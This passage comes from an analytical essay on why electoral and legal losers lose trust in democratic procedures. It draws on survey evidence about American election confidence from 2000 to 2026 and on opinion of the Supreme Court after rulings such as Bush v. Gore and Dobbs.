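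The type of election may also matter. An American presidential election gives one side the whole office, so losers may have more to fear than in a coalition system. Bäckström suggests that immediate reactions could be stronger in majoritarian countries, but existing studies cannot settle this because they do not cover the same interval in both kinds of system. In Janssen's British panels, losers became less satisfied after the 2015 and 2019 elections, which fits Bäckström's suggestion, but British politics was also unusually bitter at the time.

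The evidence supports a causal version of premise 1 for satisfaction with democracy, since who governs affects how people rate the system. The evidence that losers' goodwill suddenly collapses is much weaker. In several of the studies, losers' ratings barely changed at first, and part of the gap came from winners becoming more satisfied. Premise 4 requires losers to withdraw their consent, and a gap that comes only from winners' increased satisfaction gives no reason to expect that.

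### Four explanations and what they predict

Dawson lists three reasons why losing might lower satisfaction. The simplest is *emotion*. Defeat makes people sad or angry, and this affects their opinion of the system that produced the result. The second is *expected policy*. A farmer whose party promised higher subsidies expects to earn more if it wins than if it loses. The third is the *protection of self-image*. A woman who has spent months telling her friends that her candidate deserves to win can keep trusting her own judgment by deciding that the rules or the press were against him. She could also do this by deciding that the winner is not so bad after all, so this mechanism does not always increase distrust.

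Bäckström adds *cue-taking*, in which people adopt a view because their own side's leaders state it. Most voters cannot judge for themselves how well an election was run or what a new government will do to the courts, so they listen to politicians, commentators and friends, most of whom they chose for sharing their views.

The explanations overlap, but they differ in when they expect a gap to open and in what might close it.

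| Mechanism | When the gap should open | Who should react most | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | At once, fading later | People strongly attached to a party | Time |
| Expected policy | When voters learn who will govern and what the government plans | Voters far from the government's views | Policies that also serve losers |
| Protection of self-image | When the voter has to explain the defeat | People most committed to their choice | An explanation that spares both the voter and the system |
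| Cue-taking | After leaders and friends have spoken | People who know little about the question | Losing leaders who accept the result |

### Emotion without politics

Elections can upset people. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School professor explores the emotional toll of losing elections* (2014), the 2012 American presidential election affected the losers' happiness about twice as strongly as national tragedies did. But Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, call the findings on well-being mixed and cite research in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain that detected no significant changes in happiness or life satisfaction. Even where defeat makes people miserable, it remains to be shown that the misery affects their opinion of democracy.

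It is difficult to use elections to test whether losing itself causes the distrust, since winning brings both joy and the prospect of favourable policies. Shane P. Singh, Patrick Fournier and Jason Roy therefore looked for victories with no political consequences in a study published in *Political Psychology*. The University of Georgia's *Winning feels good. Does it change how we feel about democracy?* describes the study's three tests.

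The researchers began with the 2022 Super Bowl, the American football final, between teams from Los Angeles and Cincinnati. They surveyed people in both regions before and after the game. A conference version of the work, *Do Emotions Drive the Link Between Winning and Satisfaction with Democracy?*, describes this as a pre-registered panel, meaning that the researchers set their analysis plan in advance and questioned the same people twice. Fans of the winning team felt better afterwards, and fans of the losing team did not. Satisfaction with democracy did not change meaningfully in either group. The researchers then repeated the study around that year's football World Cup final between Argentina and France. Feelings shifted sharply, but satisfaction with democracy again stayed largely the same.

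The third test was an experiment using clips from Disney's *The Lion King*. Some participants watched the cheerful "Hakuna Matata" song and others watched the death of the hero's father, Mufasa. The clips made people happier or sadder, as intended, but did not affect their satisfaction with democracy. This test matters because the researchers controlled which emotion the clips produced, whereas football results affect people who have already chosen a team.

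Singh concludes that the study rules out "irrelevant emotions", but anger about an election is different because it has a political object. A Gore voter in December 2000 could be angry at the court or at the officials who designed the ballot, while a Cincinnati fan had no comparable grievance against American democracy. Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026), in *Angry losers?*, tested this kind of emotion more directly. In two pre-registered experiments after the American elections of 2022 and 2024, they prompted partisans to feel anger or worry about an actual defeat. This did not change people's support for political violence or for democratic norms. Those attitudes are closer to diffuse support than satisfaction is, so election anger might still temporarily lower people's satisfaction with the system without weakening their commitment to it.

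Bäckström found that a new gap took weeks to appear, which also counts against emotion as the main cause. If anger and disappointment produced the gap, it should be widest soon after the result and then narrow.

### What is left of the policy explanation

The University of Georgia's account presents the sports and film study as support for the policy explanation. The support is indirect, because the three tests removed other possible causes of distrust along with policy. Football fans, for example, have no vote to justify and no defeated candidate telling them that the referee was corrupt. The results therefore fit explanations based on self-image or cue-taking just as well.

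*Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* offers more direct evidence, finding that voters' closeness to the government mattered alongside winning or losing. People also vote for parties they do not much like, often because their favourite has no chance. Singh's earlier work, summarised in his Democratic Audit article *Voting for the winning party makes people happier with democracy* (2014), found that victory raised satisfaction especially among voters who strongly preferred the winning party. The policy explanation predicts both results, though someone who loves a party will also be happier when it wins.

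Eck, Pilet and colleagues (2026) found in *Does (dis)liking the governing parties correlate with democratic (dis)satisfaction?* that, among both winners and losers, people who like the governing parties are more satisfied with democracy. They interpret liking as a mental shortcut that leads people who like the government to assume that the system is working. On this view, people can become more satisfied without knowing anything about the government's policies, and losers who don't mind the winners may have little to be dissatisfied about.

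The coalition study doesn't fit the policy explanation well. When Dutch and Icelandic voters heard which parties would govern, they learned a good deal about the policies to come, so their satisfaction should have changed. But they may have had to see what the coalition did before they understood how it would affect them. Bäckström also allows that people may learn a government's intentions only gradually.

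Losers may also fear what the winners will do to them. *Explaining Partisan Gaps in Satisfaction with Democracy after Contentious Elections*, which uses a panel from the 2020 American election, recommends strengthening confidence in institutions to reduce the fears that losing causes, whether or not they are rational. If fear accounts for much of the gap, restraint by the winners would narrow it more than any improvement in vote counting.

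### What losers hear afterwards

Bäckström tested cue-taking indirectly, by comparing respondents who spent little time on television news and newspapers with those who spent a lot. People who know little about a subject tend to depend more on what others tell them. In the weeks after the result, winners and losers moved apart substantially among light news consumers but changed little among heavy ones, and the difference between the two groups was highly significant. He used a similar comparison to test for biased reasoning. Winners and losers diverged more among people towards the left or right than among moderates, but that difference could have been chance.

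The news result is consistent with cue-taking but does not prove it. People who follow little news may take longer to learn what a change of government involves, and so react later to the policies they expect. The measure is also based on television and newspapers, so it leaves out the politicians and friends whom people follow online.

Losing politicians give their supporters reasons to distrust elections, even in countries where elections are well run. Bäckström cites research in Denmark in which defeated candidates expressed more concern about the fairness of the election than victorious ones. He also cites a study in which electoral fraud did not widen the winner-loser gap and may have narrowed it. This would make sense if real fraud also worries winners, while unfounded accusations mainly convince the accuser's own side.

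Lavigne, Garnett and Bridgman (2026), in *(Mis)information, Polarization, and Trust in Elections*, followed Canadians over time and found that those who believed stories of fraud in American elections lost trust in the integrity of Canadian ones. Use of right-wing media and social media and rising affective polarization were also associated with falling trust. These associations cannot show that the stories caused the decline, since people who are losing trust may seek such stories out. Experiments with American fraud claims test that more directly. But Canadians are not on the losing side of an American election, so losing an election of one's own cannot be the whole explanation for distrust.

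## Trust in the running of American elections from 2000 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns satisfaction with democracy. Since 2000, American pollsters have also asked people how confident they are that officials counted the votes as voters intended. The answers are closer to the fairness judgments in premise 1 because they concern *election administration*, which covers registration, voting, counting and certification.

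### The seesaw before 2018

*Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012* (Sances and Stewart 2014) drew on about 30 national surveys and found that people who had voted for the winner were consistently more confident in election administration. The gap between the parties reversed when the presidency changed hands. According to a summary written with Paul Gronke and quoted in Election Law Blog's *Gronke, Sances and Stewart for the Monkey Cage*, Republicans were very confident in the national count from 2000 to 2006, under George W. Bush, and Democrats were less confident. After Barack Obama won in 2008, Republican confidence declined steadily and Democratic confidence rose.

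Meanwhile, the share of all Americans who were very confident in the national count fell from around 50 per cent in 2000 to around 20 per cent in 2012. If confidence depended only on winning, the drop among losers would roughly cancel the rise among winners, so something else must have been lowering it.

*Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000-2012* reports that, in surveys, voters' confidence responded to election results, both in their state and nationally, but not to the type of voting technology they used. This fits premise 2, that the result matters a lot compared with the quality of the procedure. But it is a narrow test, since voting equipment is a small part of an election and few voters can tell a reliable machine from an unreliable one. MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence* reports that confidence also depends on how close an election is, as well as who wins it.

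Charles Stewart surveyed people before and after the elections of 2014 and 2016 and found the usual pattern again, but it disappeared in 2018. Democrats won the House that year, yet Stewart reports in Election Updates' *Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election* that confidence did not rise after the vote as it normally does, and that the winning party's supporters were not especially confident. One possible reason is that Republicans kept the Senate and already held the presidency, so both sides could feel they had won something.

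### The figures since 2018

The table gives the share of each party's supporters who rated the election favourably after it was over. The Pew Research Center asked voters whether officials had run the elections across the country "very" or "somewhat" well, and grouped them by the candidate they had backed. The figures for 2018 to 2022 come from Pew's *Republicans less confident than Democrats in midterm vote counts* and those for 2026 from Pew Research Center (2026). Researchers at UC San Diego grouped people by party instead. Their 2024 figures, in the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer than half of Americans expect midterm elections to be 'free and fair'* (2026), measure confidence in the accuracy of the count, and their 2026 figures measure the broader belief that the vote was free and fair.

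| Election | Who won | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 midterms | Democrats the House, Republicans the Senate | Pew: run well | 78% | 73% |
| 2020 presidential | Democrats | Pew: run well | 21% | 94% |
| 2022 midterms | Republicans the House, Democrats the Senate | Pew: run well | 53% | 96% |
| 2026 midterms | Democrats both chambers | Pew: run well | 63% | 97% |
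| 2024 presidential | Republicans | UC San Diego: count accurate | 82% | 77% |
| 2026 midterms | Democrats both chambers | UC San Diego: free and fair | 46% | 93% |

The 2026 rows show how much question wording matters. In surveys conducted the same week, 63 per cent of Republican voters told Pew that officials had run the elections well, while only 46 per cent of Republicans told UC San Diego that the elections were free and fair. The samples also differ, since Pew's figure covers only people who voted. When the UC San Diego researchers asked people what "free and fair" meant, the dominant theme was an accurate count, but about a quarter also mentioned who can vote, freedom from intimidation or a real choice of candidates. *Trust in Elections* warns that questions of this kind mix election administration with other matters, such as how the media cover the candidates.

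The results for 2022 are the hardest to explain by winning and losing. Republicans won the House, but their voters were 43 points less likely than Democratic voters to say that officials had run the elections well. *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections*, a collection of UC San Diego reports from the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections, says that Democrats and independents became more confident after that election, but Republicans did not.

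### How much winning changed in 2024 and 2026

*Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (Kousser, Prather and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the 2024 election, 54 per cent of Republicans and 89 per cent of Democrats expected an accurate count. After Donald Trump's victory, the Republican figure rose by 28 points to 82 per cent and the Democratic figure fell by 12 points to 77 per cent, a difference-in-differences of 40 points. The 5-point gap between winners and losers after the election understates this shift because the winners had started 35 points behind.

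Before the 2026 election, 55 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans expected the vote to be free and fair. The share then rose by 38 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, so by the same formula the difference between these changes is 47 points. The estimates for the two elections are close, although different parties won and the questions differed.

In both years the winners' views shifted more than the losers', which seems reassuring for procedural agreement. Unlike the formula, a comparison with independents can roughly separate the effect of winning from that of losing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the share of independents who considered the 2026 vote free and fair was 23 points higher after the election than the share who had expected it to be. If confidence would have risen by 23 points in every group without a party at stake, winning raised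 it by a further 15 points among Democrats and losing lowered it by 32 among Republicans. In 2024 the rise among independents was 8 points, so on the same assumption winning raised confidence by a further 20 points among Republicans and losing lowered it by 20 among Democrats.

Many independents usually vote for one party, and some of them must have been pleased by the Democratic victory in 2026. Part of the rise in their trust was therefore an effect of winning, so 32 points overstates the effect of losing. Still, the calculation shows that a small fall in trust among losers can hide a larger reaction to losing if the election went better than people had feared.

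The boost from winning also fades. A little over a year after Trump's victory, confidence that officials would accurately count votes in the next election was 17 points lower among Republicans and 13 points lower among Democrats. Republicans still held the presidency, so losing office cannot explain their decline.

### Losers trust the count they know

Most people who doubt the national vote count still trust the count in their own community. After the 2026 midterms, 94 per cent of voters told Pew that officials had run the election well in their community, and 83 per cent said the same of the country as a whole. The local rating hardly changes between elections. It was about 90 per cent in 2018, 2020 and 2022, while the national rating fell from 75 per cent to 59 per cent and then rose to 74 per cent.

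Pew's figures for 2026 show the winner-loser gap widening as the question moves away from the voter's own ballot:

| What voters were confident about in 2026 | Republican voters | Democratic voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vote counted accurately | 81% | 98% | 17 points |
| In-person votes across the country counted as intended | 76% | 97% | 21 points |
| Mail votes across the country counted as intended | 44% | 94% | 50 points |

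The national count is the sum of the local ones, so if nearly everyone is right about their own community, the national count must be sound too. People who doubt it must therefore believe the problems are in other communities. That belief isn't contradictory, since fraud in a few places could decide a close election. But voters have met the staff at their own polling station and know about the staff elsewhere only from what they hear.

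Voters may distrust the people who run elections elsewhere. In a 2021 poll described in Ipsos' *Election fairness, confidence in democracy remain a partisan issue*, 71 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans said the other side was not committed to fair and accurate elections. But States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections* (2026), a survey by an advocacy group, found that only 8 to 10 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in their local election officials.

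Some of the trust in local counts is probably winners' trust. Republicans tend to live near other Republicans, and a Republican in a Republican county has usually won the local contests. Sances and Stewart found that voters react to state results as well as national ones, so local results may matter too. The local figures therefore don't by themselves show that losers trust a procedure once they have seen it working. If losers do, organisers could help people agree on procedures by letting them watch.

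### Mail ballots

The wide partisan division over mail ballots is recent. In a 2019 Ipsos poll, 63 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats were confident that mail ballots would be accurately cast and counted in the next election. By November 2021, the figures were 33 and 80 per cent (Axios, 2021). Pew asked voters about the election just held and also found low confidence among Republicans. After the 2020 election, 19 per cent of Trump's voters were confident in the mail count, as were 41 per cent of Republican voters after 2022 and 44 per cent after 2026.

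Trump had spent the months before the 2020 vote saying that mail ballots invited fraud. *The Confidence Earthquake* (2021), which extends the earlier series on confidence to 2020, therefore expected partisan attitudes to depend on the use of mail ballots in 2020 but not in earlier elections. The timing supports this explanation, since Republicans trusted mail voting as much as Democrats did in 2019. If losing the election were the only cause, Republicans would probably have lost as much faith in votes cast in person, but 64 per cent of Trump's voters still trusted the in-person count after the election.

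But voting by mail also changed during the pandemic. In 2020, 46 per cent of voters cast absentee or mail ballots, and only 17 per cent of Democrats voted in person on election day. In 2022, 35 per cent of Democrats did so, compared with 52 per cent of Republicans. Republicans who judge mail ballots are therefore largely judging Democrats' ballots. The Minnesotans who judged badly filled-in ballots in 2008 were harsher on votes for the candidate they opposed, and something similar may be happening here. The two explanations reinforce each other, because people who believe that mail ballots are unsafe will stop using them and leave them to the other party.

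Despite suspicion of mail voting, 91 per cent of people who vote by mail were confident in 2026 that officials had counted their own vote accurately, compared with 90 per cent of people who voted in person.

### Whether Republicans react more strongly

Across the four elections in the Pew figures, the share of Republican voters who said officials had run the election well ranged from 21 to 78 per cent, and the share of Democratic voters from 73 to 97 per cent. This comparison is unfair to Republicans because none of the four was a clear Democratic defeat. After Democrats clearly lost the 2024 election, 77 per cent of them still trusted the count. Trump's voters trusted the count much less after 2020, particularly for mail ballots, so Republicans do seem to have reacted more strongly to losing the presidency.

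The parties look much more alike on broader questions. Between the two Ipsos polls, the share who were confident that the next presidential election would be open and fair fell 35 points among Republicans, from 72 to 37 per cent, and rose 30 points among Democrats, from 39 to 69 per cent. The share who thought American elections were usually fair fell 23 points among Republicans and rose 25 points among Democrats. Chris Jackson, a pollster at Ipsos, summed up the attitude as "Well, I lost, so they must be failing". In 2026 the larger change was among Democrats.

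The parties differ mainly in how much they trust the vote count when they are out of power. Democrats out of power have also doubted that elections are fair, but more of them than Republicans have accepted that officials count the votes correctly. Three explanations are plausible.

Trump has rejected election results since the 2016 Republican primaries, when he accused Ted Cruz of cheating in Iowa. In KPBS's *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan describes experiments in which seeing Trump's tweets reduced trust in elections and increased the belief that they are rigged, but only among his supporters. Because the researchers decided who saw the tweets, this is stronger evidence of cause than the Canadian associations. The result also fits cue-taking, since the tweets did not have this effect on people who do not regard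 Trump as their leader.

Other findings in the same report help explain why the claims spread. When asked whom they trust to say whether an election was accurate, Democrats mostly named election officials, while Republicans mostly named Trump and their own friends and family. So if Trump says the count was rigged, an official's denial may not reach Republicans through anyone they trust.

The experiments show that such claims can lower trust, but not how much of the drop after 2020 the claims caused, because Republicans heard them for months from many people and also learned that they had lost. Other years help little in separating the effect of the claims from the effect of losing. Republican leaders stopped alleging fraud after the 2024 election, and States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* suggests that this contributed to their supporters' confidence.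 But the leaders stopped because they had won, and winning would have raised confidence anyway.

The 2026 midterms are more informative because Republicans lost and many of their leaders and defeated candidates quickly accepted the result. Lauren Prather, co-director of the UC San Diego centre, gives their acceptance as one reason Republican trust fell so little. The president soon resumed his allegations, but they were less convincing without defeated candidates to support them.

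**Differences between the elections.** Losing the presidency in 2020 may have hurt Republicans more than losing the 2026 midterms. The margins also differed, and Prather thinks the size of the Democrats' victory in 2026 made the result hard to challenge. These differences could explain why Republicans rated the 2026 elections so much better than the 2020 election. They do not explain why Republican ratings were low in 2022, when the party gained control of the House, or why Democrats rated the count so highly after losing the presidency in 2024.

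People who already distrust elections may need little persuading that the latest one was unfair. Prior distrust cannot have started the Republican decline, because in April 2020, 75 per cent of Republicans expected a fair and accurate election, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026). It better explains 2022, when Republicans had lower expectations than Democrats before the election. It may also partly explain the small fall in 2026, since Republican trust, as Prather points out, "had already declined quite a bit".

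Of the three explanations, the one based on fraud claims has the best evidence. It accounts for why Republicans turned against mail ballots in particular, and experiments support it. Prior distrust probably then kept Republican confidence low for years, even after an election in which the party did fairly well. A leader who attacks a procedure after a defeat may therefore do lasting damage to agreement on procedures. But this also means that the size of losers' reaction can vary.

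### The evidence about 2020

A year after the 2020 election, 58 per cent of Republicans told Ipsos that there had been significant fraudulent voting and that it had changed the outcome. There was no evidence of fraud on that scale. Courts rejected nearly all of the lawsuits in which Trump and his allies contested the result, and an audit in a key Arizona county, ordered by partisan leaders, confirmed that Joe Biden had won there. The lack of evidence matters because, if fraud had decided the election, Republicans' distrust would have been correct and not a sign that losing distorts judgment.

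Trump said that three million noncitizens had voted in 2016. The election-law scholar Rick Hasen, in PBS News' *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, puts the number of possible cases documented nationwide at 30. Yet in September 2026, 52 per cent of Republicans thought noncitizens could be voting, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats.

In 2020, perceived fairness collapsed among Republicans without a comparable failure in the count. In the Ipsos poll, 64 per cent of Republicans said that audits ordered by partisan leaders would make them more confident in elections, while 60 per cent of Democrats said that such audits would make them less confident. Yet after the Arizona audit had reported its findings, most Republicans still believed that fraud had decided the election. People may be poor judges of what would persuade them, or Republicans may have imagined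 an audit that found in their favour.

### Complaints about real defects

Losers are sometimes right to distrust an election, because an accurate count doesn't make it fair. In *gerrymandering*, for example, a party draws the boundaries of electoral districts to its own advantage. Suppose a state has 100 voters, 50 for each party, in five districts of 20. If the party in charge puts 18 of its opponents in one district and spreads the other 32 evenly over the remaining four, it wins those four by 12 votes to 8. The opponents get only one of the five seats, even if officials count every ballot correctly.

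A complaint about the map concerns designed fairness, since an outsider can check the map. In Przeworski's model, the map also weakens the losers' reason to comply, because their party could win half the votes next time and still get only one seat in five.

Texas began a round of redistricting in 2025, and California's voters approved their own new map the same year. In the survey by Kousser and colleagues from around the start of 2026, only 27 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans trusted that district lines fairly reflect what voters want. Democrats were more distrustful, but district lines were a concern in both parties, unlike the accuracy of mail ballots.

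Partisanship still affected whom people blamed. Among Democrats, 62 per cent agreed that the Republicans' redrawing of districts was an attempt to rig the midterms, and 24 per cent said the same of the Democrats' redrawing. Among Republicans, 47 per cent accused the Democrats and 25 per cent accused their own party. Some of the difference could be a reasonable judgment that one party's maps were worse, but Democrats and Republicans cannot both be right about that. Outcome favourability cannot explain why about a quarter of each party criticised their own side, because they objected to a practice that was likely to help them win.

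Access to voting is the other serious complaint. In the same survey, 31 per cent of Hispanic and Asian American respondents and 21 per cent of Black respondents worried that going to the polls could lead immigration officers to question them even though they were citizens, compared with 8 per cent of white respondents. The fear of interference had some basis in the government's actions. Before the midterms, the Trump administration tried to impose new national rules on mail ballots, voter identification and proof of citizenship, and sued states across the country for their voter rolls. Federal courts blocked these efforts.

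Thad Kousser attributes the Democrats' 38-point rise in confidence after the midterms partly to their victory and partly to the fact that much of what they had feared did not happen. Before the election, they had wondered whether the government would seize ballots or send immigration officers to polling places, and by the second survey they knew it had not. On this reading, Democrats became more confident partly because they had learned how the election was run. The simultaneous rise among independents supports his explanation. Because people learned how the vote went and who won at the same time, comparing surveys from before and after an election will always tend to attribute some of the effect of a well-run vote to the result.

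Improving a procedure is harder when people disagree about what would improve it. In September 2026, 60 per cent of Democrats said that immigration officers at polling places would lower their confidence, while 46 per cent of Republicans said it would raise theirs. People agree more about requiring photo identification. In the 2021 Ipsos poll, 92 per cent of Republicans, 80 per cent of independents and 68 per cent of Democrats said that it would make them more confident. Yet some national Democrats consider the requirement unfair to people of colour. A rule could therefore raise perceived fairness in both parties and still make it harder for some citizens to vote.

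Explaining the existing safeguards avoids that problem. After the 2022 midterms, researchers at UC San Diego tested real public-information campaigns about how officials protect elections, and trust rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents. That counts against a strong version of premise 2, because losers' opinions responded to information about the procedure. It is less clear whether the effect would last after the next defeat, particularly if the losing candidate told them the opposite.

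## Trust in courts and agreement with their rulings

Voters may back a party for any reason, but most people expect a judge to decide by law. In 2025, 87 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans told Pew that Supreme Court justices should keep their political views out of their decisions (Van Green (2026), in *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*). Courts are therefore a harder test than elections of whether people judge a procedure by its result. The loser of a court case is told that, in the judge's opinion, the law was against them, rather than that the other side had more votes. If they think the judge was following a preference instead, they have a reason to reject the ruling as well as to resent it.

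Courts also depend heavily on acceptance by the people they rule against. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, start from Alexander Hamilton's remark that judges control neither the sword nor the purse. American justices serve for life, so a side that loses its Supreme Court majority may wait decades for another chance, which weakens the losers' reason to comply in Przeworski's model.

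U.S. Supreme Court justices disagree about where their authority comes from. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), Sandra Day O'Connor wrote a plurality opinion declining to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion legal nationwide. She worried that giving way under political pressure would make the court look unprincipled and reduce its legitimacy. In his opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe*, Samuel Alito considered that worry misguided and argued that courts earn legitimacy by interpreting the Constitution correctly. His account leaves less room than O'Connor's for people to reject a ruling and still respect the court that made it.

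### Two views of judicial legitimacy

Political scientists have a similar dispute about the public. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and their colleagues argue that the Supreme Court has diffuse support, meaning that people stay committed to the institution even when they dislike its rulings. As Robinson and Evans summarise this work, people can accept a court whose sincere legal views differ from their own, but not one they think is pursuing partisan ends.

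Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston think that "policy agreement drives procedural perceptions" (quoted in Robinson and Evans), rather than the reverse. Bartels and Johnston found that people who believe they disagree with the court's decisions regard it as less legitimate, and that citizens are more willing to limit a court's power when doing so serves their political goals.

If Bartels and Johnston are right, premises 1 and 2 hold for courts, and premise 4 becomes more plausible, because even commitment to the institution depends on results. If Gibson and Caldeira are right, losers can be angry about a ruling and still consent to it. A correlation between agreeing with a court's rulings and seeing the court as legitimate doesn't show which view is right, because someone who already respects the court may assume its rulings are sensible and so report agreeing with them. Surveys from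 before and after a major ruling are more informative.

### Four rulings, before and after

Pew has asked Americans since 1985 whether they have a favourable opinion of the Supreme Court, and Van Green breaks down the answers by political party. Few citizens are litigants, so the table counts a party's supporters as losers if the ruling went against their side. It compares the last survey before each ruling with the first one after it. The final column shows the difference-in-differences, which is the winners' change minus the losers' change.

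| Ruling | Winners | Favourable, Republicans | Favourable, Democrats | Shift between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bush v. Gore*, December 2000 | Republicans | 76% to 80% | 81% to 61% | 24 points |
| Barack Obama's health law upheld, June 2012 | Democrats | 55% to 40% | 52% to 62% | 25 points |
| Same-sex marriage and the health law again, June 2015 | Democrats | 49% to 33% | 54% to 61% | 23 points |
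| *Dobbs*, June 2022 | Republicans | 65% to 73% | 46% to 28% | 26 points |

The shifts are surprisingly similar, though this is partly luck, since sampling error could have moved each by several points. Supporters of both parties clearly turn against the court when it rules against them. Losers changed their minds more than winners in all four cases, whereas winners' confidence in the vote count changed more than losers' in 2024 and 2026. A ruling such as *Dobbs* takes away a legal right that people thought was settled, which may hurt more than losing an election that everybody knew could go either way.

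The comparison is weakest for *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the Florida recount and made George W. Bush president. Pew's previous reading dates from October 1997, so the fall among Democrats includes the effect of any other events in the three years between. In January 2001, a few weeks after the ruling, 61 per cent of Democrats still had a favourable opinion of the court. By March the figure was 67 per cent.

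Opinions of the court also recovered among earlier losers, even though the court did not reverse the rulings. The share of Republicans with a favourable opinion rose from 40 per cent in July 2012 to 53 per cent two years later. After the 2015 rulings, it rose from 33 per cent to 55 per cent within a year. This roughly fits Gibson and Caldeira's view that a ruling lowers people's opinion of the court for a while without destroying their attachment to it.

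Democrats' opinion of the Supreme Court has not recovered since *Dobbs*. The share with a favourable opinion was 28 per cent in August 2022 and 25 per cent in July 2026. The decline began before the ruling. Between April 2021 and January 2022 the share fell by 19 points, slightly more than it fell from before *Dobbs* to after it. In September 2021 the court had let a Texas law banning most abortions take effect. The next steep fall came in May 2022, after the press published a leaked draft of the *Dobbs* opinion. In the Marquette Law School (2026) series, approval among all adults fell from 54 per cent in March 2022 to 44 per cent in May and 38 per cent in July.

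One explanation for the lasting decline is that Democrats have kept losing. The court has had a six-to-three conservative majority throughout this period, and few Democrats can expect that to change soon. Republicans were in a different position in 2015, because the court was closely divided and the next president might appoint justices they liked. By March 2018, with Donald Trump in office and his first appointee on the court, 71 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably. In elections, too, repeated defeat seems to damage trust more than a single defeat, though neither the evidence on courts nor the evidence on elections can separate the effect of losing again from that of new grievances.

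### Rulings for and against Trump

The Trump administration has brought or defended many cases since 2025, and its victories and defeats offer a further test of whether trust in courts follows agreement with their rulings. Trump was the clear winner in the Supreme Court term that ended in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025). Gallup then found that 75 per cent of Republicans and 11 per cent of Democrats approved of the court's work. The 64-point gap was three points wider than Gallup's previous record, set after *Dobbs*.

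The following term, the court ruled both for and against Trump. In February 2026 it ruled that he had no authority to impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law. In June it upheld birthright citizenship and stopped him from immediately removing a member of the Federal Reserve's board. But it also let him dismiss the heads of independent agencies and allowed new restrictions on asylum seekers.

Marquette's polls followed approval most closely. The September figures come from Conway (2026), *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, and the earlier ones from Marquette Law School (2026).

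| Survey | What had happened since the previous row | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | 78% | 43% | 31% |
| July 2025 | End of a term favourable to Trump | 81% | 45% | 18% |
| January 2026 | | 78% | 26% | 17% |
| April 2026 | Tariff ruling against Trump | 70% | 29% | 19% |
| May 2026 | | 76% | 39% | 20% |
| July 2026 | Birthright ruling against him, rulings both ways on other matters | 74% | 35% | 22% |
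| September 2026 | | 71% | 36% | 19% |

If Republicans and Democrats each made up about a third of each sample of roughly 1,000 people, a change of less than about 7 points in either group could easily be chance. The 13-point fall among Democrats in the summer of 2025 is well above that threshold. The 8-point fall among Republicans after the tariff ruling is barely above it, and most of that fall had been reversed by May. Democrats got the rulings they wanted on tariffs and birthright citizenship, but their opinion of the court hardly changed.

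Gallup recorded a much bigger reaction than Marquette or Pew. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that Republican approval fell from 79 per cent in September 2025 to 58 per cent in July 2026, while Democratic approval stayed at about 12 per cent. Overall approval was 33 per cent in July, the lowest since the series began in 2000, and 34 per cent in September (Chalfant (2026), in *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*). Over almost the same period, Republican approval fell by 7 points in Marquette's polls, and the share of Republicans with a favourable opinion fell by 2 points in Pew's. Gallup words its question differently from Pew, and Marquette makes nearly everyone choose between approving and disapproving, but neither difference obviously explains so large a discrepancy. Republican support for the court has probably fallen, but it is hard to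 say by how much.

Marquette's July survey gives some reason to doubt Gallup's suggestion that Republicans gave more weight to Trump's defeats than to his victories. Approval of the court was 74 per cent both among Republicans who thought it often ruled for Trump and among those who thought it rarely or never did. Among Democrats, 17 per cent of those who thought it often ruled for him approved, compared with 37 per cent of those who thought it rarely or never did. Approval therefore varied mainly among Trump's opponents, according to how often they believed he won.

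The Republican figures are also hard to explain by cue-taking. Trump has often criticised the court, yet 82 per cent of Republicans who approved of him also approved of the court, compared with 43 per cent of Republicans who did not approve of him. His criticism may still have lowered the court's approval among his supporters, but a single survey can't measure that change.

### Agreeing with the rulings and disliking the court

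Marquette's July survey also asked people whether they favoured each of 13 actions the court took during the term. Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some. 92 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans supported the tariff ruling, while 22 per cent of Democrats and 81 per cent of Republicans supported the asylum rulings. Large majorities of both parties favoured limiting police access to mobile phone location data.

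Support for the 13 actions averaged 62 per cent among Democrats and 60 per cent among Republicans, yet in the same survey 22 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans approved of the court. A majority of Republicans favoured nine of the actions and a majority of Democrats favoured seven, but that difference is far too small to account for the 52-point gap in approval.

Americans' approval of the court must therefore depend on more than how many of its latest rulings they like. They may give some rulings far more weight than others, and Democrats may still be judging the court by *Dobbs*, which was not on the list. People may also judge it by its reputation. Two-thirds of Democrats told Pew in 2026 that the court is conservative, while two-thirds of Republicans called it middle of the road. Most people know little else about the court. Only 20 per cent had heard a lot about the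 ruling on heads of independent agencies, and at least four in ten had no opinion of any given justice.

This complicates Bartels and Johnston's view without refuting it. Agreement seems to matter, but as a settled impression of whose side the court is on, which a few welcome rulings do not change. Organisers of a procedural agreement may therefore be unable to win back a group that has lost an important decision by letting it win several smaller ones.

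### Approval, legitimacy and the wish to curb the court

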